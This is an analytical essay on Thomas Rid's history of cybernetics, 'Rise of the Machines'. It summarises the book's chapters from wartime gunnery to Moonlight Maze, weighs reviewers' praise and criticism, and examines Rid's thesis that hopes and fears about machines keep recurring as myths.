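# Thomas Rid's "Rise of the Machines": its reception, its critics and how its argument has aged

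## What does "Rise of the Machines" argue?

Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines: A Cybernetic History* (2016) is about cybernetics, the post-war science of feedback and control, and the hopes and fears about machines that it inspired. W. W. Norton published the book in the United States, and Scribe published it in Britain and Australia with the subtitle *The Lost History of Cybernetics*. The story runs from the air defence of Britain in 1940 to a large theft of American government files, traced to Russia, in the late 1990s. Rid's biography for the Senate Intelligence Committee (2017) describes the book as the story of how a theory of machines "came to incite anarchy and war half a century later".

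Rid is a German political scientist who taught at King's College London when he wrote the book and later moved to Johns Hopkins University. He had become known as a sceptic through "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", a 2011 article and then a 2013 book, which argued that politically motivated computer attacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion, not war.

"Rise of the Machines" grew out of Rid's irritation with the prefix "cyber". He told Kaitlin Lavinder of The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that people kept calling him a cyber expert and asking where the word came from. The usual answer was the novelist William Gibson, who popularised "cyberspace" in the early 1980s. Rid went back to Gibson's 1982 story "Burning Chrome", noticed how much of it was already about cybernetic things, and traced the idea back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1940s. At first he meant to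 take the concept apart. Then he presented the material to a group of computer scientists and engineers, who to his surprise liked the history, and he decided to write it properly.

### Cybernetics and feedback

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman and used it in the title of a 1948 book that became a surprise bestseller. He used it to mean the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the result of an action to correct the next one.

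A home thermostat is the standard example of feedback, and Kirschenbaum (2016) also uses it in *Digging into the Archeology of the Future*. When the room cools below the chosen temperature, the thermostat switches the heating on. It then detects the warmth its own action produced and switches the heating off. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction works against the error. In positive feedback, each round pushes further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum grows into a howl.

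The same description applies beyond boilers and other machines. A person reaching for a glass also corrects the movement by watching how far the hand still has to go, and this similarity took cybernetics beyond engineering. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in a joint review of Rid's book and two others on the subject, describes a founding paper that Wiener wrote with the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three men wrote that organisms and machines are made of very different materials, proteins and metal, but differ less in how they behave, since both take in signals, act on them and adjust. Anyone who accepts this can go on to describe a brain, then a society or the whole planet, as a feedback system, and many people did, sometimes over the founders' protests.

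Rid writes that cybernetics "had already peaked as a serious scholarly undertaking" by 1970, a line the novelist Will Self quotes in his Prospect review, *Rise of the Machines* (2016). Most of the book is therefore about what Rid calls cybernetic myths, which outlived the science. These are shared stories, hopeful or fearful, about what machines will become.

### A failure and a success in the air war

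The book opens with a gunnery problem. In 1940 British anti-aircraft gunners almost never hit the German bombers flying high over their cities, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Rise of the Machines*. A shell needs many seconds to climb to a bomber, so the gunner has to aim where he expects the aircraft to be when the shell arrives. Wiener's task, according to Danny Steed's *Reviewing The Rise of the Machines* in The Strategy Bridge, was to predict what pilot and aircraft would do over 20 seconds of combat. A bomber at 360 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in that time. The gunner can use geometry to work out where to aim if the bomber flies straight, but if the pilot turns to avoid the fire, the gunner has to predict what a person under attack will do with the controls.

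Wiener thought such a forecast was possible. With a small grant from the National Defense Research Committee, which funded American weapons research during the war, he and Bigelow looked for the mathematics to do it. In 1942 they experimented with two spotlights in a darkened MIT classroom. One moved along an automatic track, and the other was steered by hand to follow it. The hand-steered light represented the pilot. If its next movements followed in some regular way from its previous ones, they could use the pattern to aim a gun, but Wiener could not get this to work.

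Aiming a gun at a dodging aircraft requires observing the pilot's movements and using them to correct the next shot, while the pilot responds to the gunfire in much the same way. From this problem, Wiener took the idea that man and machine had become parts of one loop, and he built his general theory on it.

Other engineers were more successful with the guns. The same committee awarded contracts for a broad range of gun directors, predictors and radar-controlled devices, and Kirschenbaum highlights two of the resulting inventions from Rid's account. The SCR-584 was a truck-mounted radar that directed the guns. The proximity fuse was a tiny radio set inside the shell that sensed the target and set off the charge close to it, so a near miss was enough. According to *Richard Brooke Roberts*, a National Academies memoir of the physicist who led much of the work on the fuse, the idea came from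 England with a scientific mission in the summer of 1940, and Roberts's group grew to 1,000 people. One early question was whether a glass radio tube could survive an acceleration 22,000 times that of gravity. By the time Germany launched its V-1 flying bombs at London in 1944, the guns had both devices, and *Richard Brooke Roberts* reports that the fuse was very effective against the bombs. Rid describes this as the first robotic war, with machines aiming at a machine.

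The book begins with the failure of Wiener's predictor, which never reached a gun, and the success of wartime gunnery against the V-1. Kirkus Reviews calls the improvement in gunnery the first triumph of cybernetics, though the word did not exist until 1948. The V-1 was also easier to predict than the piloted aircraft that had defeated Wiener, because it took no evasive action, and the fuse compensated for much of the remaining error. The grand theory came out of Wiener's failed project rather than the narrower engineering that worked.

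### From air defence to encryption

Reviewers count the book's parts differently. Grady (2016), in a review also titled *Rise of the Machines*, quotes Rid's preface, in which he sets out to disentangle "seven distinct cybernetic narratives". Self also counts seven sections. Kirschenbaum counts eight main chapters, which are followed by a closing chapter, "Fall of the Machines". The wartime chapter is probably prehistory, which leaves seven chapters for the seven narratives. These are organized by theme and overlap in time, with each going back to the start of its own story before moving forward.

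After covering the war and Wiener's theory, the book turns to automation. Its main example is SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the United States' Cold War air-defence system. The task was the same as in 1940, but with faster aircraft, longer distances and nuclear bombs. SAGE was meant to use radar on land, in aircraft and on patrol ships to log the course, speed, altitude and position of every flight across North America. Within 60 seconds its computers would show the result to operators, who would send up interceptors. The Soviet attack never came, so nobody found out whether SAGE would have stopped it. Steed thinks this helped sustain the myths, since an untested system can keep its reputation for certainty. Civilians had expectations of automation too. Alice Mary Hilton, who wrote about "cyberculture" in the early 1960s, imagined a world where "all the plows pull themselves"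 and fried chickens fly onto the plates.

The chapter on organisms is about joining bodies to machines. The researcher Manfred Clynes coined the term "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, for an astronaut adapted by technology to survive in space, and NASA commissioned a study of the idea in 1963. General Electric built enormous machines that copied or amplified a human operator's movements. One of them, an 80-ton "Beetle" for the US Air Force, was meant to handle radioactive material for nuclear-powered aircraft. The company's prototype robot weapons failed, but the image of the cyborg caught on, first in science fiction and then in Donna Haraway's feminist theory.

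Cybernetics then moved to California, which surprised its remaining founders. Self-help writers took it up first. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, drew on Wiener for the notion that people can reprogram their own minds, and in 1960 Maxwell Maltz published *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Later in the decade Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books for people who wanted to live independently. He revised it as readers wrote in, which made it a feedback system of sorts. Brand had learned his cybernetics from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who saw a person, their tools and their surroundings as parts of a single loop. Computers had until then been used for air defence and payroll, but now they came to be seen as a means of personal liberation. Brand told readers of *Rolling Stone* that computers were coming to the people, and called it perhaps the best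 news since psychedelics.

Rid then turns to cyberspace and virtual reality. He told Lavinder that helmet-mounted displays emerged at about the same time in Silicon Valley, as a tool for self-discovery, and at an Air Force base in Ohio, as a way to make fighter aircraft deadlier. In the book he extends this contrast to cyberspace in general, which privacy activists on the West Coast saw as a space of freedom and the defence establishment on the East Coast saw as a space of war.

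The chapter on anarchy covers the activists. Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange messages that no eavesdropper can read, because each person publishes a key that locks messages and keeps secret the key that unlocks them. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, and the group who called themselves cypherpunks believed this would put private life and private business beyond the state's reach. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, their recommended reading included no non-fiction.

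The eighth chapter returns to the military and to the fear of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a phrase that John Hamre used as US deputy secretary of defense. It ends with Moonlight Maze, the investigation of a long intrusion into American government networks that appeared to come from Russia. A description of the book by the literary agency InkWell Management dates the intrusion from 1996, and Kirschenbaum writes that investigators responded to it in 1998. Rid reconstructed the episode from interviews, many of them anonymous, and Kirschenbaum considers it the most thoroughly researched in the book. By one estimate, the stolen documents would have made a stack as high as the Washington Monument. The agency rightly puts "first cyberwar" in quotation marks, because nobody destroyed anything and, under the definitions in Rid's earlier work, an intrusion to steal documents is espionage.

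### The recurring-hype thesis

Rid sums up his argument in "Fall of the Machines". *Gary N. Lines reviews Rise of the Machines* quotes its opening, in which the promise comes first, then the rise and finally the fall. Near the end, Rid returns to Wiener and the 20 seconds and reminds readers that the prediction failed. His general claim is that when the technology falls short of what people expected, the myth "simply shifts its shape and escapes again into the future".

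A convenient label for this pattern is the recurring-hype thesis. The label is not Rid's phrase, and he does not set the argument out in numbered form. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A new machine appears. It does something impressive, or seems about to, and few people yet know its faults.
2. People draw a large promise from it about what machines will soon do for everyone, or to everyone. A threat counts as a promise here.
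3. The promise fails. Either the machine does not work as hoped, or it works and the large consequences do not follow.
4. Believers keep the promise. They attach it to a newer machine and a later date, and the sequence starts again.

Rid explained the first two steps to Lavinder. People see a new technology at low resolution, he said, so they think it will change everything: "We can't see the blue screen of death yet." Hopes and fears grow together because the details that would temper them are still missing. But Rid thinks hope was more common, writing in the closing pages that "most of the time optimism dominated".

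The episodes in the third step do not all fail in the same way. Wiener's predictor failed outright. SAGE was never tested in an actual attack. Public-key encryption worked, and online shopping now depends on it, but the political change that May and others promised from it did not come, and governments went on taxing and policing much as before. A counterexample to the thesis would therefore have to be a large promise that came true at about the scale and date its believers had given, not just a machine that works.

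The fourth step makes the thesis more than a list of bad forecasts. It is also the hardest to document, because it requires showing that the same promise reappears. The evidence is good for air defence, where the designers of SAGE took up the task that had defeated Wiener. It is weaker for a link between, for example, Hilton's self-pulling plows and Brand's computers for the people, which share little beyond a mood of liberation.

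Rid describes the pattern in the present tense, as something that myths about machines do, and does not confine it to the twentieth century. When Lavinder asked how the public of the 1940s had received Wiener's ideas, Rid compared cybernetics to artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, saying it had captured people's imagination in the same way.

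## What did reviewers praise, and did they find the book too broad or selective?

Most reviewers recommended the book, for largely the same reasons. They thought Rid told a long, technical story clearly and researched Moonlight Maze unusually thoroughly. They agreed much less about its faults. Will Self, for instance, wanted more philosophy and less hardware, while a reviewer for The Spectator Australia liked the military hardware best.

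### What they liked

Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that reviews books ahead of publication, gave *Rise of the Machines* a starred review and called the story "superbly recounted". Danny Steed, a former lecturer in strategy who had also worked on computer security for the British government, was even more positive in The Strategy Bridge. He thought Rid had made one invention after another understandable and had also explained the politics and strategy around each. Kirschenbaum, an English professor who has written on computer forensics, was more critical of the book but called Rid "an able explainer of gnarly technical concepts" and expected readers to learn how a proximity fuse works. Lines compared the book's accessibility with that of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, though he found Rid "garrulous". His review is less reliable, since it wrongly introduces Rid as an English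 mathematician. Steed, Kirschenbaum and Lines were judging clarity, and none of them checked the engineering against another source.

Several reviewers enjoyed how Rid moves between laboratories and popular culture. Kirschenbaum mentioned a *Life* magazine spread of a pin-up model in the mechanical arms of General Electric's Beetle, and he liked Manfred Clynes's complaint that Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator had "dehumanized the concept" of the cyborg. Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German who wrote the joint review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, picked out an Air Force pilot's helmet called the Agile Eye. According to the officer in charge, the Air Force used the same industrial designers who had made Darth Vader's helmet. Weatherby went further than Rid and concluded from such stories that science fiction did as much for the rise of digital technology as any set of switches.

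Reviewers gave their most specific praise to Rid's account of Moonlight Maze. The journalist Fred Kaplan covered the same intrusion in *Dark Territory*, also published in 2016, and Kirschenbaum thinks Rid goes much deeper. The reviewer in The Spectator Australia called Rid's account "definitive". That may be too strong, because the account depends on many anonymous interviews and later historians cannot question the same people again.

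### Endorsements and trimmed quotations

Sir David Omand was director of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, when Moonlight Maze began. On Scribe's page for the book, he says that readers can now have "the real story" for the first time. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, calls the book "a banquet", which is too general to support any particular claim. Publishers collect endorsements like these to sell books, and nobody expects them to list faults. Omand's is still some evidence of the book's accuracy, because he was well placed to notice a serious mistake. But Kirschenbaum observes that the investigators of Moonlight Maze are among the few people Rid treats with real sympathy, so intelligence officials had reason to like the chapter.

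Publishers also shorten reviews, which can make a mixed review look entirely positive. According to Book Marks, a site that collects extracts from reviews, the Financial Times called the book "fascinating if slightly frustrating" and "dazzling in parts but never quite adding up to an integrated whole". The publisher Scribe quotes only "Fascinating". The bookseller Brace Books has "Fascinating…Dazzling", and the description on OverDrive, a service for borrowing electronic books from libraries, opens with the single word "Dazzling".

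Excerpts from the other newspaper reviews left out less. Michael Saler in The Wall Street Journal did call Rid's survey fascinating, but he had a reservation about how Rid weighs bold visions of the future. Zeynep Tufekci, in the New York Times Book Review, found "a useful history" that pays attention to the social response to new machines, as a longer extract on Book Marks confirms. The word "absorbing", which Scribe quotes, does appear in John Naughton's Observer review, *The long history of ‘cyber’*. In New Scientist, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling described a "meticulous yet startling alternate history of computation". Scribe selected that line, so it is evidence that Sterling liked the book, but not that he had no objections.

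According to Rid's own page for the book, MIT Technology Review, Esquire and Fortune listed it among the best books of 2016. It was also shortlisted for *Wissenschaftsbuch des Jahres 2017*, a German-language award for the science book of the year. The same page lists more than thirty newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that reviewed it, about half of them German-language. The list includes Nature and International Affairs but no journal of the history of technology. That omission proves little by itself, because Rid drew up the list before the 2017 paperback and academic journals can take years to review a book. Still, the people who shaped the book's reputation were mostly journalists, novelists, literary scholars and students of war. Historians of technology, who were best equipped to say what was new in it, had little part in its early reception.

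### The book as a history of the Air Force

In The Strategy Bridge's *From Platforms to Control* (2019), Heather Venable, who teaches at the US Air Command and Staff College, found a different history of the US Air Force scattered through Rid's chapters, in which the service keeps trying to improve control and communication. Histories of the Air Force usually go from one kind of aircraft to the next, from bombers to fighters and then to a future mixture of piloted and unpiloted machines.

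Her version starts with the need to shoot aircraft down. A British anti-aircraft battery needed twenty people at the start of the war and only three or four by the end. Germany's V-2 rocket then made the problem much worse, because it came down too fast and unpredictably for the guns that had beaten the V-1. Rid remarks that the new missiles and the atomic bomb were "practically made to be combined". He then turns to SAGE, which he calls the largest data network the world had seen, rather than to the Air Force's own intercontinental missiles, as a conventional history would.

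According to Venable's reading, Air Force engineers in the 1970s and 1980s built a computer-generated space to help pilots cope with too much information. One later version of the equipment reportedly let pilots double their kill ratio. She sees the $400,000 helmet of today's F-35 fighter as its descendant. Rid also finds cybernetics in the fighter pilot John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent has the advantage. Venable cautions that Boyd thought command depended largely on how people deal with one another, and much less on how they deal with machines.

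This matters to Venable because her students doubt that the Air Force should claim cyberspace as part of airpower, and suspect it of grabbing power and money. She grants that they have a point, but thinks Rid's history makes the connection between air, space and cyberspace easier to understand.

She acknowledges that the reading is her own and not Rid's purpose. It shows well what a broad book can offer a specialist, but it is weaker as an explanation of the Air Force. Rid chose his episodes for their connection with cybernetics, so a reader who links them will naturally find that control and communication were always central. Testing the idea would require looking at the bombers and missiles that Rid mostly leaves out.

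### How much of it was new?

Rid presents the book as a discovery, saying that he doubted the usual story about William Gibson and "started digging". The British subtitle, *The Lost History of Cybernetics*, adds to this impression. Steed and Naughton both welcomed his correction of the Gibson story, and Lines thought Rid had recovered the lost history promised in the subtitle.

Kirschenbaum objects that this history was never lost. Scholars had already written at length about Wiener, wartime gun control, SAGE, the *Whole Earth Catalog* and virtual communities, and he names Paul Edwards, N. Katherine Hayles and David Mindell among them. His most serious point is that key sections of Rid's book closely follow the structure of Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), a history of how Stewart Brand and his circle connected the communes of the 1960s with Silicon Valley. He doesn't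 accuse Rid of copying, but the structural debt he describes does undercut the claim to have recovered a lost history.

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Weatherby calls Rid's book and Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) "the first two histories of the movement". This is mostly compatible with Kirschenbaum's view. He is right that specialists already knew most of Rid's episodes, but hardly anyone had put them into one history. Benjamin Peters, a communication scholar who reviewed Kline's book, describes two decades of books that used cybernetics to illuminate something else, such as genetics, design or French theory. He could not find a concise history of cybernetics itself before Kline's, which came out a year before Rid's.

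Kline and Rid wrote quite different books. The British Society for Literature and Science, in *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment* (2017), places Kline's story between the late 1940s and the 1970s, alongside the rise of information theory in the United States. Weatherby considers Kline's account of that theory a high point. Wiener and the mathematician Claude Shannon developed it at the same time, and both borrowed entropy, or disorder, from physics but used it in opposite ways. Shannon treated information as the disorderly background of possibilities from which a sender selects a message, while Wiener treated it as the message itself and entropy as the noise that threatened it. A reader who wants to understand cybernetics as a science, with its quarrels and institutions, will get more from Kline than from Rid.

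Rid gives most of his space to what happened outside the science of cybernetics and after its decline. Kline thinks science fiction and the counterculture helped to discredit cybernetics among scholars, while everyday speech absorbed its vocabulary. Rid makes both a large part of his subject. He also covers the cypherpunks and the computer intrusions of the 1990s, well past Kline's main period.

Rid's strongest claims to originality are therefore his account of Moonlight Maze and the long period he covers. Kirschenbaum concedes that Rid takes a longer view than almost any of the earlier scholars. The California chapters have a weaker claim because Turner had already written about that subject.

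Grady's one complaint, that the book has no bibliography or bibliographic essay, bears directly on this dispute. Notes can show where a quotation came from, but historians usually use a bibliographic essay to say whose work they built on and where they disagree with it. A few such pages on Turner, Edwards and Kline would have answered much of Kirschenbaum's objection. They would also have helped Rid's intended general readers, who had no other way of knowing which parts of the book were new.

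### Too many subjects, or too little to connect them?

In Prospect, Self made the harshest case against the book's breadth. He thought Rid began and ended his chapters well, with theory, but got bogged down in practical details in between. He found virtual reality, cyborgs and encryption interesting but thought other authors had covered them better. On encryption, he preferred *Intercept*, by the BBC's security correspondent Gordon Corera, which extends to Edward Snowden and WikiLeaks. He also found it far more authoritative on present-day cyberwarfare.

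That comparison is a little unfair, since Rid's story stops in the late 1990s and Corera devoted a whole book to computers and spies. Corera also called Rid's book "strikingly original" in an endorsement. Endorsements are weak evidence, as with Hayden's, but this one is odd because it comes from the author whose work supposedly made Rid's book unnecessary. Self may well be right that someone who wants a history of encryption should start elsewhere, but a history of encryption alone would not discuss the cypherpunks alongside the generals, as Rid does.

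Self also doubted that anyone needs cybernetics to understand digital life, pointing out that the recent books he listed on information, automation and the internet rarely mentioned it. Kline's explanation of the decline offers a good answer. If words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into ordinary language, later authors would go on using cybernetic ideas without the name. Few mentions would be expected whether cybernetics had faded away or been absorbed, so their rarity doesn't show which happened.

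His remaining, more fundamental objection is that Rid treats cybernetics as the source of all the devices people now carry, as though a theory came first and engineers then filled in the details. Self calls this view of invention crude, and encryption gives him a good example. A technical officer at GCHQ discovered the public-key method in the early 1970s, and Self attributes the progress of computing largely to the rivalry of the superpowers, so neither development needs Wiener to explain it.

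But Rid probably doesn't hold this view. His wartime chapter credits the devices that worked to other engineers, and Self himself quotes him as saying that the scientific legacy of cybernetics is "hard to evaluate". Steed had the opposite impression from Self. He thought the book's most understated achievement was to show people driving the technology, and he compared it with Walter Isaacson's *The Innovators*, which argues against giving one person credit for the computer or the internet. The book's arrangement probably creates the effect Self noticed. When an author covers weapons, communes and encryption in consecutive chapters under one word, readers will tend to assume that the first led to the others, even if the author never says so.

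Other critics objected more to how Rid connected his subjects than to the subjects themselves. The Spectator's reviewer admired the account of the war at the start of the book and of the Russian intrusion at the end, but found what came between them "more of a meander". The Financial Times reviewer thought the parts did not form an integrated whole. Venable wrote that the book "lacks an overpowering thesis" because Rid keeps his own views out of it. She credits this observation to Steed's earlier review, but Steed refers to "Rid's central argument" and discusses it at some length.

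Kirschenbaum found plenty of unity in the book. Rid returns repeatedly to machines that inspire both hope and fear, and Kirschenbaum thinks this pairing frames the whole narrative. One of his examples is that the same model of computer ran Brand's online community, the WELL, and the consoles for Minuteman nuclear missiles. The main difference was that the WELL's machine sat in a handmade wooden cabinet. The example also shows why the Financial Times was dissatisfied, because two groups can use the same equipment without influencing each other. Rid often connects his chapters through such similarities, which leaves gaps for a reader who wants to know what caused what.

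Reviewers valued different parts of the book, so cutting chapters would not have satisfied them all. Self would have kept Gregory Bateson's philosophy and dropped much of the material on hardware, while the Spectator's reviewer would probably have done the reverse. Steed thought the chapter on the counterculture was the book's biggest surprise. Kirschenbaum recommended the mix of military and cultural material to readers who knew only one side.

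### Wiener and the rest of the cast

Kirschenbaum was also troubled by how Rid writes about people, especially Wiener. He found "sometimes inexplicable disdain, even outright contempt", citing descriptions of Wiener as "a hapless professor", "publicity hungry" and "diffuse and incomprehensible". In one early scene, Wiener and Bigelow wander around Fort Monroe, a military base, looking for help with their research until the authorities escort them out. Kirschenbaum still felt he never got to know Wiener.

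Kirkus Reviews, on the other hand, calls Wiener "Rid's hero", and Grady thought it right and compelling to tell the early history through him. These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Kirkus is discussing ideas, and presents Wiener as leader of the early scientists who cared about what machines do and considered it irrelevant whether they think. Grady is defending Wiener's central place in the story, which Kirschenbaum does not dispute. Lines supports Kirschenbaum's view of the portrait's tone, saying that Rid shows Wiener as "brilliant but a bumbling egoist".

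The book's comic tone somewhat affects its argument. Rid frames the book with the failure of Wiener's predictor, and portraying Wiener as a comic figure makes it tempting to blame him rather than the extreme difficulty of the problem.

Kirschenbaum adds that almost all the figures in the book are men. One exception is Alice Mary Hilton, whom Rid describes explaining her ideas to The New Yorker while eating a ham sandwich. Donna Haraway also appears briefly. The imbalance is partly because few women held senior posts in engineering or the armed forces at the time, but that doesn't fully explain it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued about feedback with Wiener's circle at the Macy Conferences, held in New York between 1946 and 1953, where much of cybernetics took shape. Lines mentions her only as one of many names in Rid's background, whereas Peters lists her among the six most prominent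 figures in Kline's history of the same years.

### Cybernetics outside Britain and America

The episodes that reviewers describe take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States, and Russia appears mainly as the enemy. Neither Kirschenbaum nor Self complains about this, but the wider scholarship makes it look like a limitation. Peters mentions work on cybernetics in France, Germany, Chile and China, and his own research concerns Soviet attempts to build nationwide computer networks. The Soviet authorities first dismissed cybernetics as a "bourgeois science" and then adopted it. According to Kline, this reversal was partly why the CIA organised the American Society for Cybernetics.

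Peters was writing about Kline's history, which is also mostly American, and he mentioned the international side only as something other readers might miss. Kline at least stated his scope, which was the rise of cybernetics alongside information theory in the United States. Rid's subtitles describe the book as a history of cybernetics without naming a country.

The restriction matters more for Rid's thesis of recurring hype than it would for a collection of good stories, because he does not limit the thesis to any country. Nearly all his cases come from places with large American defence budgets or a Californian market for books about the future, and either could have kept a failed promise alive. The Soviet Union had the same science and its own plans for large computer networks, but no such market. Rid's pattern would look much more general if Soviet planners also moved their disappointed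 hopes on to the next machine, and more American if they simply gave up.

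## Is "myth" the right word for what the book describes?

Rid describes recurring promises about machines as myths, a word with two meanings. It can mean a false belief, which would make *Rise of the Machines* a warning about people who predict what machines will do. It can also mean a story that people act on whether or not it comes true, which would make the book a history of how such stories affected armies, communes and programmers. That history would not show whether the next prediction is right. Rid mostly uses the word in the second sense, but his conclusion about the fall of the machines depends on the first.

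### False beliefs and stories people act on

Terrill (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "myth" in an essay on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In everyday speech, calling a story a myth suggests that it is untrue and can be dismissed. Scholars also use the word for stories that people keep telling because they carry practical lessons about social life. People still bring up *Frankenstein* whenever an inventor seems to be losing control of an invention, and pointing out that the creature never existed doesn't refute the story.

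Rid's phrasing usually fits the scholarly meaning. In a passage Grady quotes, he writes that two communities "seized on the myth of cyberspace as the new frontier", and people can seize on a story before anyone knows whether it is true. Kirkus Reviews quotes his phrase "seductive power of the cybernetic mythos", which describes the myth's appeal without implying that it is false. But Rid also writes that the myth escapes into the future when the technology falls short, and a technology can fall short only of a claim about what it will do. Kirschenbaum takes him to mean that the real danger is the myth of machines taking over, not the machines, a reading that makes sense only if a takeover is unlikely.

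According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Rid draws on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. In *Work on Myth* (1979), Blumenberg argued that people tell myths to cope with a world that overwhelms them, because a danger with a name and a story is easier to live with. Each generation reworks the stories it inherits, keeping a recognisable core and changing the rest, as Shelley did when she subtitled her novel *The Modern Prometheus*. Rid's remark that the myth "shifts its shape" is close to this idea. Weatherby says Rid aims to rewrite the myth of the machine, which is also close to Blumenberg's account, since people normally drop a belief they discover is false rather than rewrite it.

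Lines lists the French critic Roland Barthes among the writers Rid refers to. In *Mythologies* (1957), Barthes treats myth as a way of speaking that makes something people have chosen look natural. His best-known example is a magazine cover of a young Black soldier saluting, apparently at the French flag. The soldier was real, but the picture made the French empire look like a plain fact that needed no defence.

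Lines doesn't say how Rid applies Barthes, but Rid could apply him to Timothy May, who, Rid told Lavinder, believed that liberty was part of encryption itself. That belief treats a political choice about who may read whose messages as a property of the mathematics, which leaves nothing to argue about. Rid found the idea fascinating but wasn't sure he agreed with it. In *Interface Mythologies*, Andersen and Pold apply Barthes to software in a similar way. They call the promises of data mining and machine learning myths, partly because people who see only a finished interface forget the work behind it.

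Cybernetics suited such stories unusually well because its founders defined it so broadly. In the German article *Der Cyber-Mythos* (2022), Winklmeier quotes the field's first textbook, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby's subject was "all possible machines", including those nobody had built, and he compared his science to geometry, which describes shapes in general. Someone working at that level of generality can talk about future machines as confidently as about present ones, and no existing machine can prove him wrong.

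### Cyberspace as a frontier and as a battlefield

Rid's two communities show why the second meaning is useful. Cyberspace is a very large number of computers exchanging signals. Calling it a place is a metaphor, which can't come true or fail to come true. But people who accept the metaphor find new things to do, because they can settle, govern, invade or defend a place.

Rid (2016) writes in a piece on cyberpunk that the 1990s were "a time of extraordinary hope", with the Berlin Wall down and Washington debating the end of history. Activists wanted to settle cyberspace, and some took the idea of a frontier seriously. In *Coming Into the Country*, a column in the archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the columnist wants to work out a social contract for the digital domain, a counterpart to the "Code of the West". He also warns that a cyberspace built to suit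 large institutions could deprive individuals of their privacy, free expression and property rights.

Defence planners drew a different conclusion. Scientific American's *What Is War in the Digital Realm?* explains that the rhetoric of cyberwar turned an abstraction into a zone of combat alongside land, sea, air and space. A 1996 report from RAND, a research institute that works closely with the US military, already held that the country had to protect "The Net" and that the best defence would be offence. By the summer of 2016, Grady writes, Congress was about to make Cyber Command an independent warfighting body, and the defence secretary was pushing it to develop offensive tools faster.

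Neither story had to be true to have these effects. The government could have left a theft of files like Moonlight Maze to detectives and counter-intelligence officers, but to military officers who think of networks as territory, a military command is the obvious response. It is harder to show that the metaphor led to the command, because the armed forces were coming to depend on networks and would have had to defend them whatever they were called.

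### What reviewers made of the word

Weatherby welcomed Rid's framing in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He thinks Rid and Kline make a powerful case for going back to the origin of the cybernetic myth, and he hopes doing so will help the humanities, which have inherited a good deal from the myth without noticing. Steed, in The Strategy Bridge, praised the book as a campaign to tame exaggerated claims about technology. Rid uses the word "myth" both ways, so Weatherby could quote him in support of returning to the myth and Steed in support of guarding against it.

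In the extract of his Wall Street Journal review on Book Marks, Michael Saler treats the book as a cultural history of "a peculiarly modern myth" more than a history of an academic field. He agrees that many of the visions were excessive, but wants to weigh this against "the value of bold dreams to inspire innovation". Steed similarly worries that Rid's criticism could unintentionally come across as cynicism, and that readers might then overlook how much people had achieved.

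Weatherby's essay contains examples that support them both. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued about brains and digital machines at the Macy Conferences and later helped create ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The mathematician John von Neumann conceived the architecture of the modern computer in explicitly cybernetic terms. Both men might have done the same work without cybernetics, but a historian who only compares promises with results won't consider that question. *Frictions* (2023), a later work on cybernetics, similarly argues that the success or failure of individual projects is a poor measure of the scope of cybernetics.

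Steed is less consistent than Saler, since he also endorses Rid's warnings about technology's "consistent inability to fulfill the promise". If the inability is consistent, saying so isn't cynical. His complaint works better as one about credit, since people can fail to keep a promise to transform society and still build something useful while trying.

### Does Rid tell a myth of his own?

Kirschenbaum thinks Rid presents cybernetics as "a kind of master narrative" for the twentieth century and beyond, and he wonders whether the book escapes the way of thinking it describes. He points to Rid's closing pages, where the machines are "a positive and negative force at the same time". He reads this as the language of cybernetics and calls the pairing a feedback loop. He also notes that the last of the eight main chapters is about war, as if the whole story had been heading there. He suspects a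 prophecy, or at least a "secular teleology", a belief that history moves towards a fixed end.

The feedback loop is a weak argument. Positive and negative feedback don't mean good and bad, and hope and fear don't form a loop just because they grow together. The order of the chapters is a better point, though it has a duller explanation, which is that the intrusions of the late 1990s came last. (Rid's title doesn't help him here, since it comes from the third *Terminator* film.)

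The charge is stronger against Rid's general claim than against his chapters. Anyone can use the documents to check a history of what people promised in 1960. But when Rid writes that the myth "escapes again into the future", he is also telling readers what to expect from machines that nobody has built yet. That makes his claim a story about the future of machines too, and because sceptics find it attractive and it seems to survive whatever happens, it looks a lot like a cybernetic myth by Rid's own standards.

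Self's version of the idea, in Prospect, might avoid some of this trouble. He thinks cybernetics was itself a sort of cybernetic system, which generated visions of the future, sent them out into the world and corrected them in response to feedback. Self says Rid understands this perfectly well, but their accounts differ. Negative feedback reduces errors, so later promises ought to be more accurate than earlier ones, whereas in Rid's account the promise changes its appearance but stays just as exaggerated. A historian could compare forecasts from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s to see which account fits better. But Self says the feedback is "ours", and an audience may well prefer an exciting vision to an accurate one.

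### What could count against the thesis?

None of these reviewers asks what observation would show that Rid is wrong, so the test that follows is neither theirs nor his. A useful comparison is Rid's earlier claim, quoted by Lines, that cyberwar has never happened, is not happening now and is unlikely to happen in future. Rid had said what he meant by war, so a computer attack that met his definition would fairly clearly count against the claim.

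Such an event is much harder to name for the recurring-hype thesis. Brand announced that computers were coming to the people, and the personal computer arrived within about a decade, which looks like a large promise that came true. A defender of the thesis can answer that Brand's real promise, which he drew from the computer game *Spacewar*, was that computers would flatten power structures. That promise mostly failed. The answer may be fair, but the defender has chosen which part of Brand's vision counts after seeing how both parts turned out, and almost any large promise has a part that failed.

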